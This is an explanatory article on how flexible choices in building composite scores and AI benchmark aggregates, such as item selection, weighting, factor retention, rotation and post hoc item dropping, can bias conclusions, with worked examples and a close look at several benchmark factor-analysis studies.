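# Researcher degrees of freedom in composite evaluation scores and benchmark aggregates

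## What a composite score is and why flexible construction biases it

A composite score is one number computed from several measured parts. For example, a clinic adds up a patient's answers to nine questions to get a depression score, and a research group averages a language model's results on a dozen benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) to get a capability score. Researchers who study people mostly use composites as outcome scales, which measure the result of a trial or survey experiment. In AI evaluation, composites are called benchmark aggregates, and people use them to rank models, track progress or support a safety decision. In both settings, the parts are called items, and the property the score should measure, such as loneliness or general capability, is called the construct.

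Any single question is a noisy measure of an attitude or a mood, and averaging several questions cancels part of the noise. In the simplest case, described in Kuzushima's *10 Things to Know About Indices*, two answers each equal the true value plus independent noise of variance σ², and their average has noise of variance only σ²/2. A composite also replaces many tests with one, but the reader can no longer see which item changed.

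Building a composite score requires deciding which items to include, how to put them on a common scale and how much weight to give each. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers. An analyst who makes them after seeing the results, or leaves them out of the report, can produce a score that favours a conclusion the data do not support, even when acting in good faith.

### The formula and the decisions behind it

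Most composites are weighted sums:

S = Σ w_j z_j = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_J z_J

Here z_j is the result on item j after rescaling, and w_j is that item's weight. The usual rescaling is standardization, which subtracts the item's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a question scored from 0 to 3 and a test scored from 0 to 100 vary by comparable amounts. A plain average of standardized items gives every item a weight of 1/J.

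The economists Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, use this form and note that the weights need not be positive or sum to one. They treat an omitted item as having a weight of zero, which makes leaving an item out an extreme weighting decision. Their main theorem concerns composites used as explanatory variables in a regression, so it does not transfer directly to outcome scales. Their broader complaint, that researchers treat index construction as neutral data processing when it embeds assumptions about what the items measure, does apply to outcome scales.

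In rough order, the decisions are these:

1. The item pool: which questions to ask, or which benchmarks to run.
2. The structure: one score or several, and which items belong to which.
3. Selection: which of the measured items stay in.
4. Scoring: how a raw response becomes a number. A five-point answer can keep its five points or collapse into agree and disagree; a model's half-correct solution can earn half a point or nothing.
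5. Rescaling: how to make items comparable.
6. Weights: equal, chosen by theory, or estimated from the data.
7. Missing data: what to do about a skipped question, or a benchmark on which nobody ran a given model.

Even with only two acceptable options at each of the seven steps, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible versions of the score. A study plan that names a well-known questionnaire as its outcome, such as the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, still leaves the scoring partly open. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 flexible choices in a typical experiment, including trying different ways to score an outcome that the researcher has already chosen. An analyst can discard items that correlate poorly with the rest, dichotomize the answers, or replace a simple sum with estimated weights. Kuzushima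 points out that statistical methods for finding the weights also require technical decisions, such as how many underlying concepts to allow.

### Scales and indices

The effect of dropping an item from a composite score depends on how the items relate to the construct. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, explain this with two health questionnaires. One, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. On the traditional reading, depression exists independently of the questionnaire and causes the answers. Methodologists call this a reflective model, and a composite of this type can be called a "scale". The items of a scale are interchangeable in principle, so if one is dropped, the score still measures the same thing, but less accurately.

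The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, which together make up health-related quality of life. Franklin and colleagues find it more plausible that these items define quality of life than that some prior quality of life causes a person's mobility. This makes the model formative and the composite an index, whose items need not correlate. Without mobility and self-care, the index would accurately measure a different construct.

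Suppose a treatment improves mobility but does nothing for pain. Its effect on an index is a blend of its effects on the parts, so the choice of parts largely determines whether the treatment appears to work. A scale gives more protection, but only if the treatment affects the items only through the construct. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, a talking therapy that reduces overeating but leaves depression unchanged would lower the PHQ-9 appetite item, and therefore the total. Keeping or dropping that item would then change the finding, even on a proper scale.

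Researchers often disagree about which model fits. Franklin and colleagues treat both readings of the PHQ-9 as competing hypotheses, and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reports that most authors now reject formative measurement. That dispute is about whether an index measures anything beyond its parts. It does not justify removing mobility from the sum and keeping the old name. Benchmark aggregates raise the same problem. A general capability score makes most sense as a scale, with one broad ability behind many test results. A safety score that adds up truthfulness, refusal of dangerous requests and absence of bias looks more like an index, so choosing its items comes close to defining safety.

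### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Analysts often justify dropping an item by pointing to reliability. Classical test theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and random error e, so that X = T + e. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Nobody observes T, so researchers estimate reliability from how strongly the items correlate with each other, most often with Cronbach's alpha. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardized version, for k items with a mean inter-item correlation of r̄:

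α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Adding items raises alpha even if their mean correlation stays the same. At a mean correlation of 0.30, ten items give an alpha of 0.81 and twenty give 0.90. Removing a weakly correlated item can also raise alpha. If four items correlate at 0.40 with one another and a fifth correlates at only 0.10 with each of them, alpha is 0.66 with the fifth item and 0.73 without it. An analyst using a cut-off of 0.70 can therefore justify deleting the fifth item, and may never check whether it covered a part of the construct that the other four miss.

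Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend alpha as a useful lower bound to reliability. It equals reliability only under a restrictive condition, roughly that every item reflects the true score equally strongly. Alpha also cannot establish that a scale measures one thing, because, as *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* notes, a test of several different traits does not necessarily have a lower alpha than a test of one. For an index, alpha is mostly irrelevant because the parts need not correlate, so a low alpha is a poor reason to delete any of them.

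### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom". The term covers the choices open to whoever collects and analyses the data, such as when to stop collecting, whom to exclude, and which measures to combine or transform. To show what such choices can do, they ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard the other piece (p = .040). The data were real and the statistical methods legitimate, but the result depended on choices that the write-up left out.

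Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right decision and a desire to find something. In about 30 articles on reaction times, they found researchers discarding responses as "too fast" at cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these is clearly wrong, so researchers can choose the one that gives the result they prefer. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcome measures, conditions or participants to reach significance, and regarded it as a petty offence.

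Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still get a misleading p-value if the choice of analysis depends on the data. Write y for the data and φ for the analytic choices. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). A researcher who looks at the data, makes sensible choices and then runs one test computes T(y; φ(y)), and would have run a different test on different data. The p-value refers to what would happen over repeated samples, so it depends on those other tests even though nobody ran them. Gelman and Loken distinguish this from fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best, and they suspect that most researchers who deny fishing are right.

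One of their cases involves a composite score. A study of arm circumference, social status and men's support for economic redistribution gave American participants a questionnaire scale from its Danish sample, and the expected interaction was not significant. The researchers noticed that two items correlated weakly with the others and removed both, reasoning that European-style market intervention might sound odd to Americans. The shortened scale had an alpha of 0.72, and the interaction became significant. The researchers disclosed this in their supplementary material, and their reasoning is plausible. But it is hard to believe that they would have looked for weak items if the full scale had produced a significant interaction.

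Rubin, in *the garden of forking paths*, describes the same mechanism for the rule "drop the item if alpha is too low". The rule will delete the item in some samples from a population and keep it in others, so the procedure contains two possible tests of one hypothesis, and Rubin would halve the significance threshold to account for this. A rule based only on correlations among items should do less harm than one applied after seeing the difference between groups, but in practice the same person usually sees both the correlations and the difference. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, insist that "forking paths" describes how people, themselves included, work without a preregistration (a dated public plan), and is not an accusation of misconduct.

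### How fast the errors add up

Suppose a treatment has no effect. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, but five independent tests have a 22.6% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). Researchers can build far more than five composites from the same data. Ten items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, of which 968 contain at least three items, and this doesn't count different choices of weights.

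Treating those as 968 independent tests would imply that a false positive is practically certain. This greatly overstates the risk, because composites built from the same items are correlated. Even if ten equally variable items are uncorrelated, the sum of all ten and the sum of any nine correlate at about 0.95. A fluke in one sum therefore usually appears in the other, and testing the second adds little risk. Simmons and colleagues simulated a small version of this with 20 observations per group, in which a researcher tests two outcomes that correlate at 0.50 and also tests their average. The simulation gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. That is nearly double the nominal 5% rate, even though a composite of two outcomes is the smallest possible. Adding flexibility in sample size, covariates and experimental conditions raised the rate to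 60.7%. They did not simulate choosing among more than two outcomes and the ways of combining them, so estimates for longer scales have to come from simulations of item dropping.

Selection distorts the size of an effect as well as its significance. If five independent estimates all have a true value of zero, the largest will on average be 1.16 standard errors above zero. Wicherts and colleagues add that flexible choices are most effective at producing a desired result in small samples, where each decision shifts the result more.

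### Effects, rankings, trends and thresholds

Studies of people usually use a composite score to estimate a treatment effect, the difference in mean score between two groups, and report it with a standard error and a p-value. The 5% significance level is a crude standard, but critics can measure inflation of the false-positive rate against it. Benchmark aggregates are typically used for rankings, trends or threshold decisions, often without a significance test. This makes the bias harder to express as an error rate and easier to overlook. There is another opportunity for bias when an aggregate is built from published results, because whoever builds it can see which models each choice would favour.

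A modest change in weights can reverse a ranking. If model A scores 80 and 60 on two benchmarks and model B scores 70 and 68, A leads by 70 to 69 under equal weights. With weights of 40% and 60%, B leads by 68.8 to 68. This reversal does not come from sampling error, and a larger test set would not resolve it, because the two weighted averages measure different things.

Trends in scores depend heavily on how the scores are rescaled. Suppose three successive models answer 50%, 75% and 90% of questions correctly. Percentage points and log-odds are both standard ways to report these results. In percentage points, progress slows, from a gain of 25 to a gain of 15. On a log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, both gains are 1.10, so progress is steady.

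A threshold turns a continuous score into a pass or a fail, so a small choice in how the score is calculated can change the result when the score is near the threshold. A model that scores 95, 95 and 20 on three safety tests averages 70 and passes a requirement of 70. The same model would fail if the evaluator used the lowest score or gave the third test slightly more weight.

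## How factor analysis choices decide what a score measures

Cronbach's alpha cannot show whether a set of items measures one thing, so researchers usually use exploratory factor analysis (EFA) to find out. EFA explains the correlations among items by a smaller number of unobserved factors, without fixing the structure in advance. Researchers often use the result to decide whether to report one score or several, and which items go into each. To get that result, they must choose how to compute the correlations, how to extract the factors, how many to keep, how to rotate them and what to name them.

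### The common-factor model

EFA starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. In benchmark data, the respondents are AI models and each column holds the scores on one benchmark. The analyst then correlates every pair of columns, using the scores themselves (Pearson correlation) or only their ranks (Spearman correlation). The analyst can also transform the scores first. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that factor analysis assumes normally distributed variables with no upper or lower limit, whereas accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Converting accuracy to log-odds (the logit transformation) removes those limits.

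The common-factor model for one respondent is

z = Λf + ε

Here z holds the respondent's standardized scores on p items, f holds the respondent's positions on k factors, and Λ is a table of factor loadings, which give the strength of the relation between each item and each factor. The last term, ε, holds whatever is unique to each item, including measurement error. If the unique parts are unrelated to the factors and to each other, the correlation matrix has the form

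Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations among the factors and Ψ the unique variances. With a single factor, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. EFA works in the other direction and looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations. Confirmatory factor analysis uses the same model, but the researcher sets some loadings to zero beforehand to test a particular structure.

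### Extraction and principal components

Maximum likelihood and principal axis factoring, two common methods for estimating the loadings, split each item's variance into a shared part and a unique part. Principal component analysis (PCA) often appears in the same software menu but makes no such split. It finds the weighted sums of the items that capture the most total variance, including noise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that PCA, read as a factor model, assumes that ε is zero. For benchmarks, this would mean that quirks of wording or answer format never affect a score.

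The choice between principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis can change which items pass a loading cut-off. Suppose four items all correlate with one another at 0.30. In a one-factor model, each loads at 0.55, and the factor accounts for 30% of the total variance. In PCA, each loads at 0.69 on the first component, which accounts for 47.5%. An analyst who requires loadings of at least 0.60 would keep all four items after PCA and none after factor analysis.

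Evidence is mixed on whether factor analysis or PCA works better for benchmark data. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) averaged each model's factor scores and compared the averages with human preference ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. Across 13 models, the rank correlation was 0.73 with principal axis factoring and 0.28 with PCA, but a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. Averaging components also gives the smallest one as much weight as the largest, which few people would do in practice. Kearns tested how well each method's ability estimates predicted a task left out of the analysis. His factor-based model had a lower average error than PCA (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

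### How many factors to keep

Most rules for the number of factors use eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the variance along one principal component, and for p items the eigenvalues add up to p. The main rules are:

- **Eigenvalue above one** (Kaiser's rule). Keep a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds 1, the variance of a single standardized item.
- **Scree plot.** Plot the eigenvalues in descending order and keep those before the curve flattens. Two analysts can see the bend in different places.
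- **Parallel analysis.** Generate random, uncorrelated data with the same number of rows and columns, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue beats the corresponding random one, often at the 95th percentile.

Other analysts keep enough factors to explain a chosen share of the variance, or compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which improves with better fit and worsens with extra parameters.

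Kaiser's rule doesn't account for sampling error. When the items are completely uncorrelated, chance still pushes some sample eigenvalues above one. With n respondents and p items, the largest is about (1 + √(p/n))². That is about 1.8 for 12 items and 96 respondents, and about 3.4 for 44 items and 60 respondents. Parallel analysis corrects for sampling error, which makes it stricter than Kaiser's rule in small samples.

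Parallel analysis can also miss real factors when they correlate strongly. For example, 12 tests might form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.85 within each group and 0.75 between the groups. Two factors correlated at 0.88 generate this pattern exactly. Yet the first two eigenvalues are 9.75 and 0.75, so Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep only one factor. More respondents would not help, because the second eigenvalue stays below one at any sample size. Tests that appear to share one factor may therefore measure two strongly correlated abilities.

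Methodologists have not settled on a best rule for choosing the number of factors. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026), a simulation study comparing 15 methods, still describes this choice as a methodological challenge, especially in large models.

### Rotation, cut-offs and names

Once the analyst has fixed the number of factors, infinitely many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well. Rotation chooses among them, usually to make each item load strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Suppose a two-factor solution gives these loadings for four tests:

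| Test | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Both solutions imply the same correlations: 0.65 within each pair of tests and 0.33 across pairs. The unrotated solution suggests a general ability with 75% of the common variance, plus a smaller contrast between the pairs. The rotated solution suggests two separate abilities with 50% each. An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, gives a third solution in which each test loads at 0.81 on one factor and at zero on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.51. So a claim that one factor "explains 75% of common variance" depends on the rotation as well as on the data. An orthogonal rotation such as varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated,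 tends to break up a general factor even when the data contain one.

Analysts then apply a cut-off, often 0.30 or 0.40, to decide which items belong to a factor, and they can also use it to justify removing items with weak loadings. Finally, they name each factor. Maimon and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to propose names from the tasks with the highest loadings. They called one factor "Social / Ethical Judgment", although its two strongest loadings were 0.38 on a dataset of online comments and 0.33 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A cut-off of 0.40 would leave this factor with no items.

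Factor names affect what readers think a score measures, though they do not affect the calculation. BBQ, a test of social bias, loads at 0.73 on a factor that Maimon and colleagues labelled "Entailment & Bias". According to Kearns, an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023) placed BBQ under "Reasoning". The same test could therefore count towards a bias score in one framework and an intelligence score in the other.

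Monte Carlo simulation can show which of these steps matter most. Researchers generate many artificial datasets from a known structure, vary the analysis, and see how far the results diverge. In simulations covering choices throughout the EFA process, how to determine the number of factors and which rotation to use were critical decisions. Some kinds of data were more sensitive to these choices than others, so a choice that changes little in one dataset may change a lot in another. The variation that comes from analysts' choices is avoidable, since it would disappear if they all used the same procedure.

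### One, three, five or eight factors in benchmark data

Studies that treat AI models as respondents and benchmarks as items have reached very different counts.

| Study | Models × tests | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 × 27 | Parallel analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 × 12 | Fit of confirmatory models | A general factor and one narrower factor |
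| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | Parallel analysis | Five factors |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Zhu | 96 × 12 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

Burnell and colleagues called their three factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Kearns notes that the model fitted poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence and assigned benchmarks to abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. That structure did not fit, so they settled on a model with a general factor, on which the benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81, and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The final model therefore came partly from the data,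 even though the method was confirmatory.

Differences in the data explain some of the disagreement, because the same method, parallel analysis, has produced counts of one, three and five factors. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data and 0.79 in the data used by *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The more strongly all the tests correlate, the less variance remains for factors beyond the first. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, but the two studies are not independent replications because they used the same leaderboard.

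Kearns analysed 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Analysing subtasks separately can reveal distinctions that are lost when a leaderboard averages them into one column. Researchers choose whether to analyse subtasks or whole benchmarks before they apply any rule for how many factors to keep, and that choice can change the result.

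The rule probably matters more for the eight factors of Maimon and colleagues. With 60 models and 44 tasks, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed one if the tasks were uncorrelated. An eigenvalue above one is therefore weak evidence of a real factor when there are so few models relative to tasks. The eight factors could still be real, because actual benchmark scores correlate strongly, which leaves less room for noise. The analysis also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which makes eight separate skills easier to find than one general ability with eight variations.

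Maimon and colleagues checked how stable the solution was. Removing 30% of the models at random rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees on average, and removing one task at a time rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees, so the pattern does not depend on a few models or tasks. Extracting six or seven factors instead of eight changed the structure much more, by 43 to 60 degrees. Because every check uses the eight-factor solution as the reference, the researchers cannot show from these results that eight is the right number, and they do not claim that there is a unique correct count.

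Running every rule on every table would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the data. Zhu did part of this on one table, where Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all kept one factor, while BIC selected four. So the common rules can agree when the benchmarks are few and highly correlated. This agreement gives some support to a single-scale index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, although several highly correlated abilities would produce the same result.

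### Removing the effect of model size

A general factor in benchmark data may really measure model size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on unrelated tests can rise together even if no single ability links them. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. For each of the 19 subtasks, he fitted a logistic curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), then correlated the variation in accuracy that the curves left unexplained.

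The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis kept six factors, up from five. Size therefore explains part of the overlap, but much of it remains. Other aspects of scale may explain some of the rest, since the parameter count doesn't measure how much training data a developer used.

Kearns then compared four factor models, each with five factors. In a standard model on raw accuracy, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In his preferred model, which allowed size to influence the factors and used transformed accuracies, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. He concluded that his model removes a dominant factor that appears to stand in for size.

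Another of the four models casts doubt on this explanation. It used the transformed accuracies but left size out, and its largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the preferred model. So the transformation, which converted accuracy to log-odds after allowing for guessing, was enough to split the dominant factor. The preferred model's three largest factors also still correlated with size, with R² values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42. Even the case for including size depended on the measure of fit, since two information criteria favoured including it but the chi-squared statistic favoured leaving it out.

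### What an analysis plan fixed and what it left open

Zhu's study is a useful test of how far an analysis plan can limit these choices. Zhu examined whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as professional writing or banking support, measure anything distinct from general capability. Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, with 548 model configurations. Each configuration is one model at one reasoning or effort setting, so the same model can appear several times. Minimum coverage rules left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and all the main tests used these 96.

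Parallel analysis, the planned rule for choosing the number of factors, clearly supported keeping one. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57. Zhu also wanted to know how dominant that factor was, but in a one-factor solution the factor's share of the common variance is 100% by definition. The share therefore had to come from a three-factor extraction, in which the first factor held 74.5%, meeting the planned requirement of more than 50%.

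Because developers often do not publish the size of their newest models, Zhu used release date where Kearns had used parameters. For each benchmark, a linear regression on release date removed the part of the score that the date predicts, and Zhu repeated the factor analysis on the remainder. If b holds the slopes and σ_d² is the variance of the dates, the covariance matrix changes from Σ to

Σ_r = Σ − σ_d² b b′

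The plan required the first factor's share to fall by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, from 74.5% to 59.6%, and Zhu reported the test as failed. The 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data were consistent with no fall or with one twice as large. The 0.1-point miss therefore has little scientific meaning, but by reporting a failure, Zhu kept to the threshold set before the result was known.

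A plan can stop an analyst from adjusting a threshold to suit the data, but the threshold may still have a weak basis, as Zhu's did. Zhu set it after reading Kearns as showing that a correction for size cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%, and later acknowledged that this reading was mistaken.

In a third test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks formed their own factor after the adjustment for date. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so they did not. Zhu also ran an exploratory extraction of three factors, which the planned rule did not support. All four economic benchmarks loaded on one of these factors, at 1.01, 0.84, 0.54 and 0.50, but so did a test of general knowledge, at 0.69, and a hard coding test, at 0.82. The original plan had classed that coding test as economic, and the paper moved it to scientific coding. Because so many non-economic tests load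 on it, the factor is not clearly economic. Zhu describes it as "agentic and work-realistic" and treats the separation as a hypothesis to test on new data.

In the last test, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The factors came from the training data alone, so the models being predicted could not influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, the average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. The factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

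This advantage depended on the prediction method. Elastic net, another linear method, gave an improvement of 0.036. With two decision-tree methods, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu relied on ridge regression because it had the lowest error. That is a reasonable criterion, and 96 rows are few for decision trees, but the plan had not named a method, so Zhu chose one after the errors were available. The linear result is also weak evidence about economic benchmarks in particular, because the average gain on the eight other benchmarks was larger, at 0.048.

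| Choice | What the plan said | What Zhu did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rules | Provisional minimums | Kept them after checking coverage only | They set which benchmarks and models enter |
| Unit of analysis | One row per base model | One row per configuration | The fall is 24.1 points with the planned unit, 14.9 without it |
| Number of factors | Parallel analysis | Followed it for the verdict and explored three factors | The economic benchmarks separate only with three |
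| Threshold for the fall | 15 points | Left it unchanged | The main analysis fails by 0.1 points |
| Economic group | Included the hard coding test | Moved that test to scientific coding | It loads at 0.82 on the supposed economic factor |
| Prediction method | None named | Ridge regression, with three others reported | Tree methods reverse the result |

The plan fixed the retention rule and the thresholds, and Zhu reported failures on both. It left the choice of prediction method open, and Zhu departed from the plan on the unit of analysis and the grouping of benchmarks. Zhu lists these departures in the paper, but also reports not running several planned robustness checks, including one that would have swapped benchmarks between groups.

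The evidence for the plan's timing is also limited. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the snapshot, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards. Zhu accepts that such records are weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp. They also cannot show what Zhu had already seen on the public leaderboard.

### Related models as separate respondents

Factor analysis usually treats respondents as independent draws from a population. Two settings of one AI model share the same training and most of the same strengths, so they are closer to one person taking a test twice. Counting them as separate respondents gives that model extra influence on the correlations. It also overstates the effective sample size, which lowers the threshold for keeping a factor in parallel analysis and can make confidence intervals too narrow.

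Zhu planned to use one row per base model, but the main analysis used configurations. Zhu called this the more conservative choice, which is hard to justify without seeing both results. With one row per base model, 89 complete rows remained, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and the fall after adjusting for date grew to 24.1 points, so the failed test would have passed. The departure from the plan therefore decided the verdict, but it does not look like an attempt to get a favourable result, because it worked against Zhu's hypothesis.

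The size of the change is more worrying than its direction. Zhu built the smaller table by keeping the highest-scoring row for each base model, so its 89 complete rows should all be among the original 96. If so, removing seven rows raised the first factor's share by almost 16 percentage points. Changing the input similarly raised the share, to 94.5% with Spearman-style rank correlations and 91.8% with a logit transformation, although Kearns's version of that transformation had split his dominant factor. One factor still dominates after all these changes, but its exact share is too unstable to support a test that depends on a difference of a few points. The ridge regression prediction result was much steadier, with an improvement of 0.038 after Zhu removed duplicates.

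Larger leaderboards make the problem harder to see. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, using clustering methods and their own judgement to remove redundant ones. Kearns, working with a later version of the same leaderboard, removed only the 181 models with incomplete results and kept 4,395. With 19 subtasks and 4,395 independent models, the largest eigenvalue expected from random data would be about 1.14. If those models carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, it would be about 1.71. A factor that passed the first threshold might therefore fail the second.

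## Dropping items after seeing the data and leaving them out of the report

A trial may ask participants ten questions about loneliness but compute its score from only seven. Choosing which items count after seeing the data is called post hoc item selection, and its harm depends largely on why each item was deleted. A researcher may delete an item because it loads weakly on a factor or because alpha rises without it, but may also delete one because the treatment did not seem to work on it. In either case, the published report may describe a seven-item scale without mentioning the three omitted items, so readers cannot tell that any were removed.

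### Deleting items by a statistical rule

Common statistics software makes it easy to delete items by rule. SPSS, which is popular in the social sciences, can recalculate alpha with each item left out in turn. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) suspect in *Big little lies* that this option encourages researchers to rerun their analyses on shortened scales. A loading cut-off in factor analysis has much the same effect.

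These rules use only the correlations among items, which gives some protection against false positives. In normally distributed data, the correlations within each group carry no information about the difference between the group means, so a rule based on them is as likely to delete an item that favours the treatment as one that counts against it. If the analyst applies the rule once and then runs one test, the expected difference is still zero when the treatment has no effect, and the false-positive rate stays close to 5%. Rubin's proposal to halve the significance threshold is stricter than necessary here.

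The protection is slightly weaker when the analyst pools both groups to compute the correlations, as often happens. If two items differ between the groups by chance in the same direction, their pooled correlation goes up. With 50 people per group, a typical chance difference raises it by only about 0.01.

A rule for dropping items can overfit the sample even if it ignores the treatment effect. Suppose five items all truly correlate at 0.30 and 100 people answer them. Each sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the ten correlations will typically range from about 0.16 to 0.44. One item will look weakest by chance, and in some samples deleting it will raise the sample alpha. But because the five items are equally good, the deletion lowers the true alpha from 0.68 to 0.63. The researcher then reports an alpha computed from the same answers used to choose the items, and that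 figure tends to be too high.

Published work shows signs of this pressure. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examined reported alphas in three very large datasets, looking for an excess at the usual cut-offs of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and found too many values at 0.70. Deleting items until a scale passes would produce this pattern, but so would leaving studies with lower alphas unpublished.

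### Choosing items by their results: a worked example

Selecting items distorts results far more when the choice depends on the observed treatment effect. Suppose a trial has five items and the treatment affects none of them. For each item, the analyst divides the difference between the groups by its standard error to get a z value. With no true effect, z varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then keeps the three items with the highest z values and averages them.

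The expected bias takes four steps to work out:

1. Find the expected z values after ranking. For five independent draws from a standard normal distribution, they are 1.163, 0.495, 0, −0.495 and −1.163.
2. Add the top three: 1.163 + 0.495 + 0 = 1.658.
3. Find the standard deviation that a sum of three z values would have without selection. For k items that all correlate at r, it is √(k + k(k − 1)r). With k = 3 and r = 0, this is √3 = 1.732.
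4. Divide: 1.658 / 1.732 = 0.96.

The composite therefore has an expected z of 0.96 instead of 0. If the items correlate, each z value has a shared part g and a part e_j that belongs to item j alone:

z_j = √r g + √(1 − r) e_j

The shared part raises or lowers all five items together, so it cannot affect their ranking. Selection acts only on the individual parts, and at r = 0.5 these are √0.5 = 0.707 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated items.

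| Quantity | Uncorrelated items | Items correlating at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected z, highest item | 1.163 | 0.822 |
| Expected z, second item | 0.495 | 0.350 |
| Expected z, third item | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the top three | 1.658 | 1.172 |
| Standard deviation of an unselected sum | 1.732 | 2.449 |
| Expected z of the composite | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Without selection, the composite would exceed 1.96 in the treatment's favour 2.5% of the time. Under a normal approximation, selection raises that rate to about 12% for uncorrelated items and 6% for items that correlate at 0.5. The increase is therefore much smaller for good scales, whose items correlate, than for an index whose parts hardly correlate.

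Longer questionnaires leave more room for selection. Keeping the best five of ten items gives an expected z of 1.65 if the items are uncorrelated and 0.67 if they correlate at 0.5.

A larger trial reduces the bias in the estimated effect but not in the test. With 50 people per group, one standard error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a z of 0.96 corresponds to an apparent effect of 0.19 standard deviations. With 5,000 per group, the apparent effect is only 0.02, but the expected z is still 0.96 and the false-positive rate is unchanged. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated researchers who test several outcomes and report a significant one. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate reached roughly 40%, and larger samples did not lower it.

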